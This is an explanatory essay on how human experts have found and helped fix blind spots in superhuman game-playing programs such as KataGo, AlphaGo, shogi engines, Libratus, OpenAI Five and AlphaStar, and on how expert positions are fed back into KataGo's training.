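# What human experts can contribute to AI systems that have surpassed them

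## How can an AI be far stronger than its experts and still have faults they can find?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs better than the best people under ordinary conditions. Chess programs reached that level in the 1990s and Go programs in the 2010s. A superhuman system can still have blind spots, which are kinds of situations that it systematically misjudges, usually because they were rare in its training. A domain expert, someone with deep knowledge of the subject or of one narrow part of it, can sometimes find these blind spots despite having almost no chance against the system in a normal contest.

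The best-studied case is in Go, where an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo in 2022. KataGo is an open-source program stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the kind of position that led to the loss. It hardly ever arises in games between people, but an opponent who knows how can produce it reliably.

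### The rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A liberty counts only once, even if it is next to two stones in the group. Three stones in an L shape in open space, for instance, have seven liberties rather than eight, because one empty point is next to two of the stones.

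An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent normally cannot play there, because the new stone would have no liberties, unless the move takes the group's last liberty and so captures it. The opponent can therefore capture a group with one eye by filling all its outside liberties first and the eye last. A group with two separate eyes is called alive, meaning it is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes with a single move. A group that cannot make two eyes, escape or otherwise avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are on the board.

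At the end of a game of Go, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points to compensate for moving second. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Capturing one large group can swing the score by dozens of points, so a program that misjudges whether a single group is alive can lose a game it has otherwise played well.

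### Network, search and self-play

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program similar to AlphaZero but more efficient. DeepMind had used AlphaZero to master Go, chess and shogi. Programs of this kind are built around a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value).

The network does not usually choose the move by itself. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses it to examine continuations, adding one position at a time to a tree that starts from the current board. To decide where to add the next one, the search walks down the tree. When the program is to move at position $x$, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the largest value of

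$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the network's value estimates for the positions examined so far beneath $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the move leading to $c$, $S$ is the number of positions already in that part of the tree, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with high value estimates so far, and the second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy but have been explored little. On the opponent's turns, the walk picks the position that is worst for the program, with the same kind of bonus for less-explored moves. When the search reaches its limit, the program generally plays the move it explored most.

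That budget is measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines before choosing a move. More visits make play much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, ranked among the world's top 500 players with 8 visits, and became superhuman somewhere above 128 visits.

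In self-play, the program plays games against itself and the network learns from the records. Its policy shifts towards the choices the search made, and its value estimate shifts towards the actual winner. Because the network with search is stronger than the network alone, the network is always imitating a somewhat better player, and the next search starts from a better network. KataGo began with random moves and used no human games. Its 2022 network was trained on about 57 million games of self-play.

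### What a rating predicts

Players and programs alike carry Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected score. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, then A's expected share of the points (one for a win, half for a draw) is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a player rated 1,000 points below the opponent, the exponent is 2.5. Since $10^{2.5}$ is about 316, the weaker player's expected score is 1/317 per game, or roughly 0.3%, which is about three points in a thousand games.

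The formula can also be used to estimate rating gaps from results. Wang and colleagues had the 2022 network, without search, play 3,200 games against an older KataGo that used 1,600 visits. The network won 27, a score of 0.84%, which implies a gap of about 828 points (their own figure was 823). By adding such gaps, they placed KataGo with 512 visits more than 600 points above the best human player. They acknowledged that the weak point of this procedure is its assumption that rating gaps add up: if A is 800 points above B and B is 800 above C, then A must be 1,600 above C.

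A more direct measurement came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He lost the first and won the other two, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Another report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points and says that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while he had five hours. Three games are a small sample, and Shin won the last two largely by avoiding fights and protecting his starting lead. But he had a substantial head start as well as more time, and KataGo remains clearly stronger on an even board.

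A win rate like 0.3% doesn't limit what the weaker player can do, partly because it describes whole games, begun from an empty board and played at a fixed speed. An expert who would lose 997 games out of 1,000 can still show that the engine is wrong about a single position, because they can set it up directly, spend a week on it, consult other programs and compare the engine's verdict with the truth.

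The Elo rating itself is also limited, because it gives each player a single number fitted to results against whichever opponents were in the pool, and those opponents were mostly trying to play well in general. It doesn't measure how a player would do against someone who had prepared for that player specifically. Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, called an adversarial policy, whose only purpose is to beat one particular system (the victim). It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Under the Elo formula, that score would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo, and therefore more than 1,200 above any human. But when the researchers let the public play the adversary on an online Go server, its rank after more than 2,300 games was around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

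### Average strength and worst-case strength

Two different quantities are at work here. Write $u(\sigma, \pi)$ for the average result of player $\sigma$ against player $\pi$, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and letting each side take Black half the time. The average strength of a system $\pi$ is its mean result over some population of opponents, and this is roughly what a rating tracks. Its worst-case strength is its result against whichever opponent does best against it. Game theorists express the second idea as exploitability:

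$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

The maximum is over all possible opponents, and $v$ is the value of the game, meaning the result when both sides play perfectly. If each player plays each colour equally often, $v$ is zero. A perfect player then has exploitability 0, and a player that some opponent can beat every time has exploitability 1.

Two rock-paper-scissors players can have the same average strength but very different exploitability. Suppose one always chooses rock and the other chooses at random, with equal chances. Both break even against a crowd that plays all three options equally often, so their average strength is identical. But the first has exploitability 1, because an opponent can always win by playing paper, while the second has exploitability 0.

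For KataGo the adversary's record gives a number. Winning 97.3% of games is an average result of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so the exploitability of KataGo with 4,096 visits was at least about 0.95 on a scale that stops at 1. "At least" matters. Nobody can compute the maximum over all opponents in a game with around $10^{172}$ positions, so any particular attack supplies only a lower bound, and a failed search for attacks supplies no upper bound at all. (Which is awkward for anyone hoping to certify a system as safe by testing it.)

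No program plays Go perfectly, so KataGo's exploitability was bound to be above zero, but people were surprised by how little it took to find an opponent that good at exploiting it. The adversary needed about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and a person could then learn its method. More search made KataGo less vulnerable, but with ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

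True exploitability is infeasible to compute, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used more practical standards. One is that a robust system should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Another is that training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of compute. KataGo failed both, although its average strength was far above any human's. David Wu, its creator, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

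Non-transitivity makes this possible. A relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Ratings rely on something like this, but the Go results violate it. KataGo beats human amateurs, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. One of the people who trained the adversary, a novice at Go, won games against it by hand.

No set of ratings can describe a loop like that. Suppose A scores 90% against B, B scores 90% against C, and C scores 90% against A, with equal numbers of games in each pairing. Each player scores 50% overall, so the best-fitting ratings are equal and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing, which is off by 40 percentage points each time. More games would not reduce the error, which comes from using one number per player.

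### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program can play itself millions of times without encountering every kind of attack, because in self-play the same network chooses the moves for both sides. Apart from some deliberate randomness, training contains only the positions that the network's own choices lead to.

Suppose the network wrongly takes a certain kind of group to be safe. Training exposes the mistake only if one side attacks such a group and captures it. But the attacking side uses the same network, which also rates the group as safe and gives the attacking moves low probability, so the search rarely tries them. With $\alpha$ set to 1 for illustration, an unexamined move with a policy probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of only about 0.03 after 1,000 visits to the position. In most games nobody attacks, the group survives, its owner wins, and the result enters the training data as evidence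 that the group was safe. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that a program whose only opponent is identical to itself in strength and reasoning may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on unusual ones.

Wu's comments on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* give a more specific account of the fault that Pelrine used. It involves cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a closed loop. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so it had to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. Simple addition works on a group that branches like a tree, but on a large loop the totals can travel round, so that the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A correct method would have to keep track of what it had already counted,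 which takes up more of the network and is harder to learn.

The network had little to gain in training from learning the harder method. Wu estimated that large loops which are not already safe for some other reason probably appear in fewer than 0.1% of games, and in top professional play a notable case comes up only once every few years. By that estimate, the easier method is right more than 99.9% of the time. Even at 0.1%, 57 million games would include 57,000 with such loops, but the network also had everything in the other 99.9% to improve on.

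Besides the winner, KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Wu's original paper suggested that this gives direct feedback about which stones the network had wrongly predicted to be safe. The feedback helps when a misjudged group is captured. But if neither side attacks the group, it still counts as safe at the end, and the feedback repeats the mistake.

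Wu put his confidence in this explanation at above 70%, and he had some evidence for it. When he edited misjudged positions to break the loop and left the rest of the tactical situation alone, the misjudgement disappeared. A later result weakened his claim about convolution. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points directly, and trained it by self-play. Playing with 65,536 visits a move, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the adversary. The scarcity of examples is now the better supported half of his explanation. Consistent with this, KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions that already contained such loops, and within two months the network's predictions on many of those positions had changed dramatically.

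### Do the loops disappear as players improve?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a serious reason to expect that non-transitivity, in which styles of play beat one another in circles as in rock-paper-scissors, would be a minor issue for a program as strong as KataGo. The paper proposes that the games people enjoy share a shape. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of non-transitivity among players of similar skill, the game looks like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, and wide in the middle, where many styles form such cycles. It narrows again near perfect play, where, on this view, skill decides almost everything.

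Go provably contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the next and the last beating the first. The construction is artificial. Each player uses its early moves, on its own half of the board, to signal a number that identifies its strategy. Both players then look up in a prearranged table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. Such strategies are very weak, and no one would use them in a serious game.

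Czarnecki and colleagues tested the narrowing at the top by sampling about 1,000 computer players for each of several games, with different search depths, and grouping together players whose results against each other formed loops. The groups were largest at middle strength and shrank towards the top, though the test for Go used only a 3-by-3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in human games from the website Lichess, with the most non-transitivity at the ratings where most players are.

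The result implies that self-play becomes a safer way to train as the program improves. In a perfectly transitive game, playing against its current self is enough to guarantee that the program progresses. When there are loops, it needs a varied population of opponents that covers the styles at its level. If the loops shrink as skill increases, the program needs a smaller population.

Wang and colleagues pointed out that their results are hard to reconcile with this. KataGo was near the top by any ordinary measure, yet it formed a loop with a beginner-level program and a human amateur. Applied to those three players alone, the grouping method of Czarnecki and colleagues puts them all in one group, as it would rock, paper and scissors.

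Both measurements can be correct. The chess data came from people trying to beat any opponent they faced, and the sampled programs were general-purpose search programs. Neither set included a player trained against one fixed victim, so neither can show how much damage such a player would do. Among opponents who try to play well in general, strong players probably do fall into something close to a single order, with few loops. The Go evidence counts against concluding from this that a strong player has little to fear from weak ones. Czarnecki and colleagues did not quite draw that conclusion. They noted that human players had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and suggested that non-transitivity might be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people.

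Experts who have no chance against a system in ordinary play can therefore still do several kinds of useful work. They can play against it to look for mistakes, and collect positions it misjudges for its developers to use as starting points for training. When a machine finds an attack, as one did in Go, a person can work out why the attack succeeds and whether it would work on other systems. Experts can also write tests for a system and judge answers that it and its critics disagree about, which is much of what they now do for language models. These jobs call for different abilities. The Go novice who beat the adversary needed very little skill, whereas ruling on a disputed chess position may take a grandmaster, a second engine and several days.

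## What have experts found by playing against a stronger machine?

In October 2015 Fan Hui, the European Go champion, spent five days at DeepMind's offices in London playing AlphaGo, which played Lee Sedol five months later. Fan was a 2-dan professional; the top rank is 9 dan. According to Diamond and Manning (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, he played formal games in the mornings, with an hour per player before stricter time limits applied, and informal games in the afternoons, at about 30 seconds a move. Fan lost all five formal games but won two of the five informal ones.

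Even in the formal games, AlphaGo made some bad moves. At move 60 of the third game, it placed a stone in a corner where the stone could not live. The match referee, Manning, called the move "particularly crass" in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. Fan could probably have won with a quiet reply soon afterwards, but he overreached at move 65 and lost. Manning had also played AlphaGo himself and lost by about 17 points. He noticed what looked like a couple of elementary errors by AlphaGo, but wasn't strong enough to exploit them.

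### What Fan Hui found as an adviser

DeepMind then invited Fan back to help prepare AlphaGo for the match against Lee. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, Fan says he played it "in the morning, afternoon, all the time" to learn its strengths and weaknesses. He says he found a big weakness but doesn't describe it. A team member then explains that AlphaGo was extremely good at most of the game but very poor in certain kinds of position, and that the team had trouble predicting when it would enter one. In those positions, it could mistake a dead group of stones for a living one, or the reverse.

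The AlphaGo team called these errors delusions. David Silver, who led the research, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they occurred in around one game in five and lasted for tens of moves. AlphaGo otherwise seemed to play far above any human level. The one-in-five figure sounds like the team's own count, so it's unclear how much of the problem Fan discovered and how much he confirmed.

Fan could find such a fault largely because it was common. If delusions occur independently in one game in five, a tester who plays five games has a 67% chance of seeing at least one ($1 - 0.8^5$), and 14 games, or a few days' play, raise the chance to 95%. For a fault that appears in one game in a thousand, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 games, so a tester who plays normally will probably never see it. To find a fault that rare, a tester has to steer deliberately towards strange positions, as Kellin Pelrine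 later did against KataGo.

The developers had little time to act on what Fan found. According to the Coconote transcript, they tried several remedies, lost one of two games in an internal evaluation match in a way that would have looked "extremely foolish" in public, and then froze the code while delusions were still a realistic possibility. AlphaGo did improve a great deal between the two matches. The version that played Lee was three to four handicap stones stronger than the one that played Fan, according to notes on a talk by lead programmer Aja Huang in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. But DeepMind was also training its networks further during this time, and these accounts don't separate Fan's contribution from the effect of that training. His games clearly gave the team a warning, and Silver predicted a 4–1 win over Lee based on the rate of delusions.

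Fan kept playing AlphaGo nearly every day for months after the Lee match and began to focus on explaining its style. He told Quartz that once AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning reached about 70%, it stopped taking risks and protected a small lead. This did not surprise AlphaGo's designers, who had built it to maximise the probability of winning, not the margin. But Fan's rule of thumb helps anyone looking for faults, because many moves that looked weak to human players were cautious moves in a won game. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries*, reported that in September 2016 DeepMind published Fan's commentaries on all five Lee games, written with the 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang.

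### Lee Sedol's game four

Lee had much less access to AlphaGo before his match. He had seen its games against Fan, but a weaker version had played those, and he had no practice games against it. *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016) reports that Fan, who refereed the match in Seoul, had to keep AlphaGo's playing style secret. Lee therefore had to look for weaknesses during the match.

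Lee lost the first three games to AlphaGo. In the third, he tried a double ko, a tactic that had worked against older programs. A ko is a shape in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before recapturing. A double ko is two connected kos. Silver recalled that no earlier program had handled one correctly, and that Lee created his out of nothing. AlphaGo handled it perfectly.

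In the fourth game, on 13 March 2016, AlphaGo was ahead by its own estimate when Lee played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said during the game that AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that made no sense to the commentators, and resigned after move 180. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) covered Hassabis's account of the mistake.

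AlphaGo made the mistake partly because of how it chose which moves to examine. DeepMind had first trained its policy network to imitate strong human players, and the network gave move 78 a probability of 0.007%, according to the team's check in the documentary. Chris Maddison, a contributor to AlphaGo, gave the rounder figure of one in ten thousand in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Under a search rule like the one described earlier for KataGo, with $\alpha$ set to 1, an unexamined move with a probability of 0.007% gets a bonus of about 0.002 after 1,000 visits to the position, and about 0.07 after a million. The search would therefore have examined the wedge very little before Lee played it.

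That can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo also went wrong after the wedge was played. In his slides, Huang suggested two possible causes. One was a horizon effect, where the right answer lay too deep in the search tree, and the other was a weakness in the value network, which had been trained on too few similar positions. Both could be true, and Huang doesn't seem to have chosen between them.

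People also disagreed about whether Lee had refuted AlphaGo's position or only confused it. In the documentary, one member of the team argues that if AlphaGo couldn't convert its advantage, it had never been winning. But the later report that an improved version finds the correct reply to move 78 suggests that the wedge could be countered. If so, AlphaGo's favourable estimate before move 78 may have been right, and its faults were that it replied wrongly and then took about eight moves to lower its estimate.

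### DeepMind's response

After the game, Silver said in a statement printed by beSUCCESS that AlphaGo's reliance on self-play made it hard to know where the holes in its knowledge were, and that it was "hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". In January, he had said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that humans had tricks the team could not train against. The programmers also said they weren't good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves, according to WFDD's *After three losses, master Go player scores win against computer*.

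By the end of June, Huang had told an audience in Leiden that the problem was fixed. The commenter who took notes on the talk understood that the team had mostly trained AlphaGo more, until it played the position correctly. This is good evidence that AlphaGo no longer made that particular mistake, but much weaker evidence that similar weaknesses had been fixed. Someone in the audience asked how many of those remained.

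Silver later considered more reinforcement learning the right cure for delusions. If a program wrongly evaluates a position as winning, it will play the position out, lose, and correct its evaluation. In ordinary play, the next version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its games against strong human players, and AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, beat an earlier version 100–0. Silver accepted that correcting one error can introduce another, but argued that in two-player games self-improvement still leads towards perfect play if the program has enough capacity to represent every position separately.

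That condition is the weakest part of the argument, because no real network can represent every Go position separately. It has to generalise from the positions it has seen, and KataGo's blind spot about cyclic groups shows that self-play can leave a misjudgement uncorrected. A 100–0 score shows a large gain in average strength, but AlphaGo was already very strong on average when it lost game four.

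By contrast, game five showed that a machine's move can look worse than it is. AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die at moves 58 and 59, when it could apparently have rescued them and gained a decisive advantage. Silver said the whole team was convinced that it was suffering another delusion. But Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) explain in *Game 5* that when Fan studied the data, he found that the estimated chance of winning had barely moved and that the dead stones still had some use. They still call the choice foolish compared with the best available move. AlphaGo won the game. Fan suspected that the unexpected gain had made Lee overconfident and led him to play safe at move 79, but thought nobody could know whether a bolder move would have changed the result.

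### Shogi professionals who could practise first

Shogi, or Japanese chess, shows more clearly what advance access can do. In the Denō-sen, a series of matches between professionals and programs, organisers of the later events lent each professional the program he would face, and the developers could not change it before the game. In 2014 Masayuki Toyoshima reportedly played nearly a thousand practice games against his opponent, YSS, and was the only one of five professionals to win. In 2015 the professionals won the series 3–2, with two of their wins coming from known faults in the programs.

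Takuya Nagase beat the shogi program Selene with a bishop move. A shogi piece that moves into the last three rows may promote, and a promoted bishop keeps all its old moves and gains new ones, so a player almost never has a reason to decline. Selene's developer had left unpromoted bishop moves out of the program to save search time, and Nagase had discovered this in practice. On move 88 he gave check with a bishop and didn't promote it. Selene failed to register the move properly, left its king in check and lost for making an illegal move. Nagase believed he was already winning, so he may not have needed the fault.

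Chikara Akutsu's win over AWAKE left no such doubt. He arranged his pieces so that AWAKE would drop a bishop deep in his territory, where he could trap it. An amateur had already beaten AWAKE with the same idea at a public challenge some weeks earlier. AWAKE dropped the bishop on move 20, and its developer, Ryoichi Kose, resigned for it after Akutsu's reply. The weakness was in AWAKE's search, which went deep enough to find the immediate gains from the drop but not deep enough to find that the bishop would be lost. Kose, who had once trained to become a professional, was unhappy that a professional had used a known trick. The game was a poor spectacle but a very efficient test, since it confirmed the weakness in 21 moves.

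These programs were roughly as strong as good professionals, and perhaps stronger in many positions, but not clearly superhuman. AWAKE had won the qualifying tournament for programs, and Selene had come fourth. No program beat a reigning holder of the Meijin title, one of the game's highest, until Ponanza did so in 2017 by two games to none. The professionals had similar access in 2014 but lost that year's series 4–1. Practice made it possible to find a weakness, but most of the players who practised didn't find one they could use.

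### How Libratus used its opponents' bets

In January 2017, four poker professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. They played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players bet over four rounds as shared cards appear and can bet any amount up to all their chips. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and tried unusual bet sizes to look for weaknesses in the program's strategy. Libratus used those same bets to determine which parts of its strategy to repair.

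The process worked roughly as follows:

1. Before the match, Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified version of poker. The simplification grouped similar hands together and allowed only certain bet sizes.
2. In the early betting rounds, Libratus played from this stored strategy. If a professional bet an amount that wasn't on its list, it treated the bet as one of the nearby listed sizes.
3. In the later rounds, it calculated a fresh strategy for the rest of the hand, using the actual bet.
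4. Overnight, a part of the system called the self-improver looked at the unlisted bets that the professionals had made. It gave priority to sizes that they used often and that were far from any listed size.
5. It then computed proper responses to the chosen bets and added them to the stored strategy for the following days. Sandholm said that it repaired about three holes a night.

Suppose the list contained bets of one and two times the pot, and a professional bet 1.4 times the pot. If Libratus treated this as a pot-sized bet, it would call with some hands that were good enough against the smaller bet but not against the actual one. A professional who noticed could repeat the bet with strong hands and win a little extra each time. But repeating it also made Libratus more likely to correct its response to that bet size.

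The self-improver computed its new responses with the same game-theoretic methods as before, to make Libratus less exploitable by any opponent. It did not copy the professionals' play or try to predict their habits. The professionals unintentionally showed which parts of an enormous game deserved more computation, and a bad bet could be as informative as a good one.

Libratus won by \$1,766,250 in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind, a compulsory opening bet, was \$100). All four professionals lost chips, from \$85,649 for Kim to \$880,087 for Les. Chou said during the match that each time they found a weakness, it was gone the next day. But the overnight repairs probably explain only part of the win, because Libratus also recalculated its play within each hand. Brown and Sandholm's later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 without repairs during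 the match.

### Video games: thousands of players, or one live match

OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a game in which teams of heroes try to destroy each other's base, began with a bot for one-against-one play. In August 2017 a professional known as Pajkatt beat the bot in a game by buying an unusual item early on, and OpenAI added that item choice to the bot's training. Members of the public later found that they could lure the computer-controlled soldiers on the bot's side into chasing them around the map in a growing crowd while the bot's defences wore down. OpenAI said it could fix this in the same way, but that the full game between teams of five would need a system able to handle unfamiliar situations.

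In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a version of Dota 2 restricted to 17 heroes. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Almost all the players lost, even though they had many attempts against an opponent that didn't change and no reputation to protect. The 42 defeats are more useful to a developer than a few thousand more wins would be, provided that someone studies how they happened.

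AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, changed too often for its opponents to study it well. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, using a different trained network in every game. In a live exhibition in January 2019, MaNa faced a new version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, instead of seeing the whole visible area at once. He repeatedly flew a transport with two strong units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar pulled its army back to defend, which gave MaNa time to build a force that won the game.

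DeepMind noted that this version had trained with the camera for only a week. By October 2019, DeepMind had a new AlphaStar that ranked above 99.8% of active players. It had trained partly against "exploiter" programs designed to find its weaknesses. This training was a general remedy and owed little to MaNa's win.

### The conditions that helped

The table gives the position at the time of each match, judging strength by normal play.

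| System | Clearly superhuman then? | What access did the players have? | What happened to the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | No | Ten games over five days | Delusions remained in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Yes, except during delusions | Lee had none beforehand; Fan had tested it for DeepMind | A later version answered move 78 correctly |
| Selene and AWAKE, 2015 | No | Practice with the version they would face | The rules kept it in place for the match |
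| Libratus, 2017 | Yes, at two-player no-limit hold'em | 20 days, with changes overnight | The self-improver repaired selected holes |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Yes, in restricted Dota 2 | Four days of public play | OpenAI ended public play |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | No | MaNa had played five earlier networks | DeepMind retrained the system more broadly |

Several of the best-known wins therefore came against systems that weren't yet clearly better than the best people. These wins are still relevant because a fault like Selene's has little to do with general strength. But Lee's win and the 42 defeats of OpenAI Five are stronger evidence about superhuman systems. All of these are famous cases, and nobody has run a controlled comparison of different kinds of access.

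Repeated play against a fixed opponent seems to have mattered most. A player who sees an odd reply can set up the same situation again to find out whether it was an accident. Fan did a little of this even in his formal match, repeating an opening from an afternoon game and then changing a move to see how AlphaGo would respond. Nagase could test Selene's handling of the bishop as often as he liked. The professionals who played Libratus had only a day or so to test a suspicion before the program changed, and AlphaStar's opponents in December faced a different network in every game.

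Experts find a machine's weaknesses with less effort when they share notes. One amateur demonstrated in public the trap that beat AWAKE, and a professional could then use it. Fan knew more about AlphaGo's weaknesses than any other player outside DeepMind, but he was bound to secrecy and couldn't tell Lee what he knew. The secrecy was reasonable for a contest, but it meant that the match tested what Lee could find alone in five games.

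Experts are less free to play oddly in a public match than in testing, where they can lose a hundred games without harm. Refusing to promote a bishop or leading a line of creeps around the map would normally waste time, and a professional with a title or a prize at stake has good reasons not to try it. Fan thought that Lee had hurt his own chances in the third game by abandoning his usual style.

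## How do positions supplied by experts become part of an engine's training?

When an expert finds a position that an engine misjudges, the developers can't simply type in the right answer, because the engine's knowledge is stored in millions of numbers, none of which stands for a particular move or shape. DeepMind published little about how it corrected AlphaGo, but KataGo's creator, David Wu, has explained his methods in release notes and on Go forums.

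### Seeded positions

One option is to train the network to copy the expert's moves, as DeepMind did with human games for AlphaGo's first policy network. But the network then learns the expert's mistakes too. This makes copying a poor choice when the engine is far stronger than the expert, even if the expert is right about a particular position.

Wu uses seeded positions instead. A seeded position comes from outside the program and serves as the starting point for some of its self-play games. Posting as lightvector, in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), he asked players to send him positions from joseki (standard sequences of play in a corner) that KataGo misjudged. He put such positions through the following steps every month or so:

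1. A player sends a game record that contains the position, preferably with variations that show how play might continue.
2. Wu adds the record to the files from which the training program takes starting positions.
3. The program sets up a position from the record and plays both sides from there, with its usual search.
4. The network learns from this game as it does from any other.

The expert supplies the board position, and the program works out the right play for itself. Suppose the record contains a strong move that KataGo overlooks. In games that start just after this move, the side that played it will do well, and the network's estimates will change accordingly. If the move is actually bad, that side will do badly, and the developers will have wasted only a little computing time. A fairly weak player can therefore safely contribute to a very strong program.

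Seeding also makes rare positions more common in training. Suppose a shape arises only after two moves, each of which the program would choose one time in a thousand. In ordinary self-play, the shape would appear about once in a million opportunities. According to KataGo's training site, 62 volunteers uploaded 407,608 training games in one week in late 2026. If each game offered one opportunity, the shape would probably not appear that week. Seeding 0.1% of the games with it would produce about 400 examples.

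The starting position matters because both sides still use the same network. If a game starts before the overlooked move, both sides may miss it, and the result may reinforce the old mistake. It can also be hard to tell which move the engine is overlooking. As lightvector pointed out, KataGo sometimes rejects a good move only because it has missed another move deeper in the variation. He posted an illustrated guide to finding that deeper move by exploring the variation with the engine, which takes more patience than playing strength.

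### Hint positions

A hint position is a seeded position with a suggested move that the program must examine. Wu described the method in *Experimental Neural Nets*, KataGo's 2020 release notes. It is used when KataGo would otherwise hardly look at the right move.

Ordinary self-play already tries some unlikely moves. At the start of each search, the program replaces 25% of the policy's probability with random noise. According to KataGo's documentation of its methods, this is loosely like picking about 11 legal moves at random and giving each a probability of around 2.5%. On an empty board with 361 points, any particular move has about a 3% chance of being picked.

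The documentation shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%, 0.03% or 0.11%. These figures were still higher than those for almost every other move, since most legal moves in Go are absurd. Wu therefore changed the noise so that half of it favours moves that the policy ranks above most others. He hadn't tested this change in controlled runs. In a hint position, the suggested move always receives noise and a deeper search, so its exploration doesn't depend on luck.

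In the search formula given earlier, with $\alpha$ set to 1, an unexamined move with a probability of 0.008% gets a bonus of about 0.0025 after 1,000 visits to the position. If noise raises its probability to 2.5%, the bonus is about 0.79, roughly 300 times as large, and the search will almost certainly try the move. If the continuations go well, the move's average value rises and the search visits it more, even without the noise. If they go badly, the search turns to other moves and the policy learns little from the suggestion.

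KataGo also gives surprising discoveries extra weight in training. For each fully searched position $i$ in a game, it measures how far the search's preferences differ from the policy's original probabilities. Call this difference $D_i$ (it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If the game has $N$ such positions, the average number of copies of position $i$ that go into the training data is about

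$$w_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j}$$

In a game with 100 fully searched positions, KataGo adds a position that accounts for a fifth of the total surprise to the training data about 10.5 times. It leaves out a position with no surprise half the time. A successful hint produces this kind of surprise, so the network trains on that position repeatedly.

### Knowledge written into the program

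Wu also gave KataGo some knowledge of Go directly, including knowledge about ladders. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty and the defender keeps extending it to two, and the stones zigzag across the board. The defender usually loses the whole group unless a friendly stone lies in the ladder's path. That stone may be a dozen lines from where the chase begins, which makes ladders difficult for a network that passes information between neighbouring points.

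Ordinary code in KataGo works out whether a ladder succeeds and marks the result on the network's input, alongside the positions of the stones. Other inputs mark the groups with one, two or three liberties. The network still has to learn how to use this information, but not how to calculate it.

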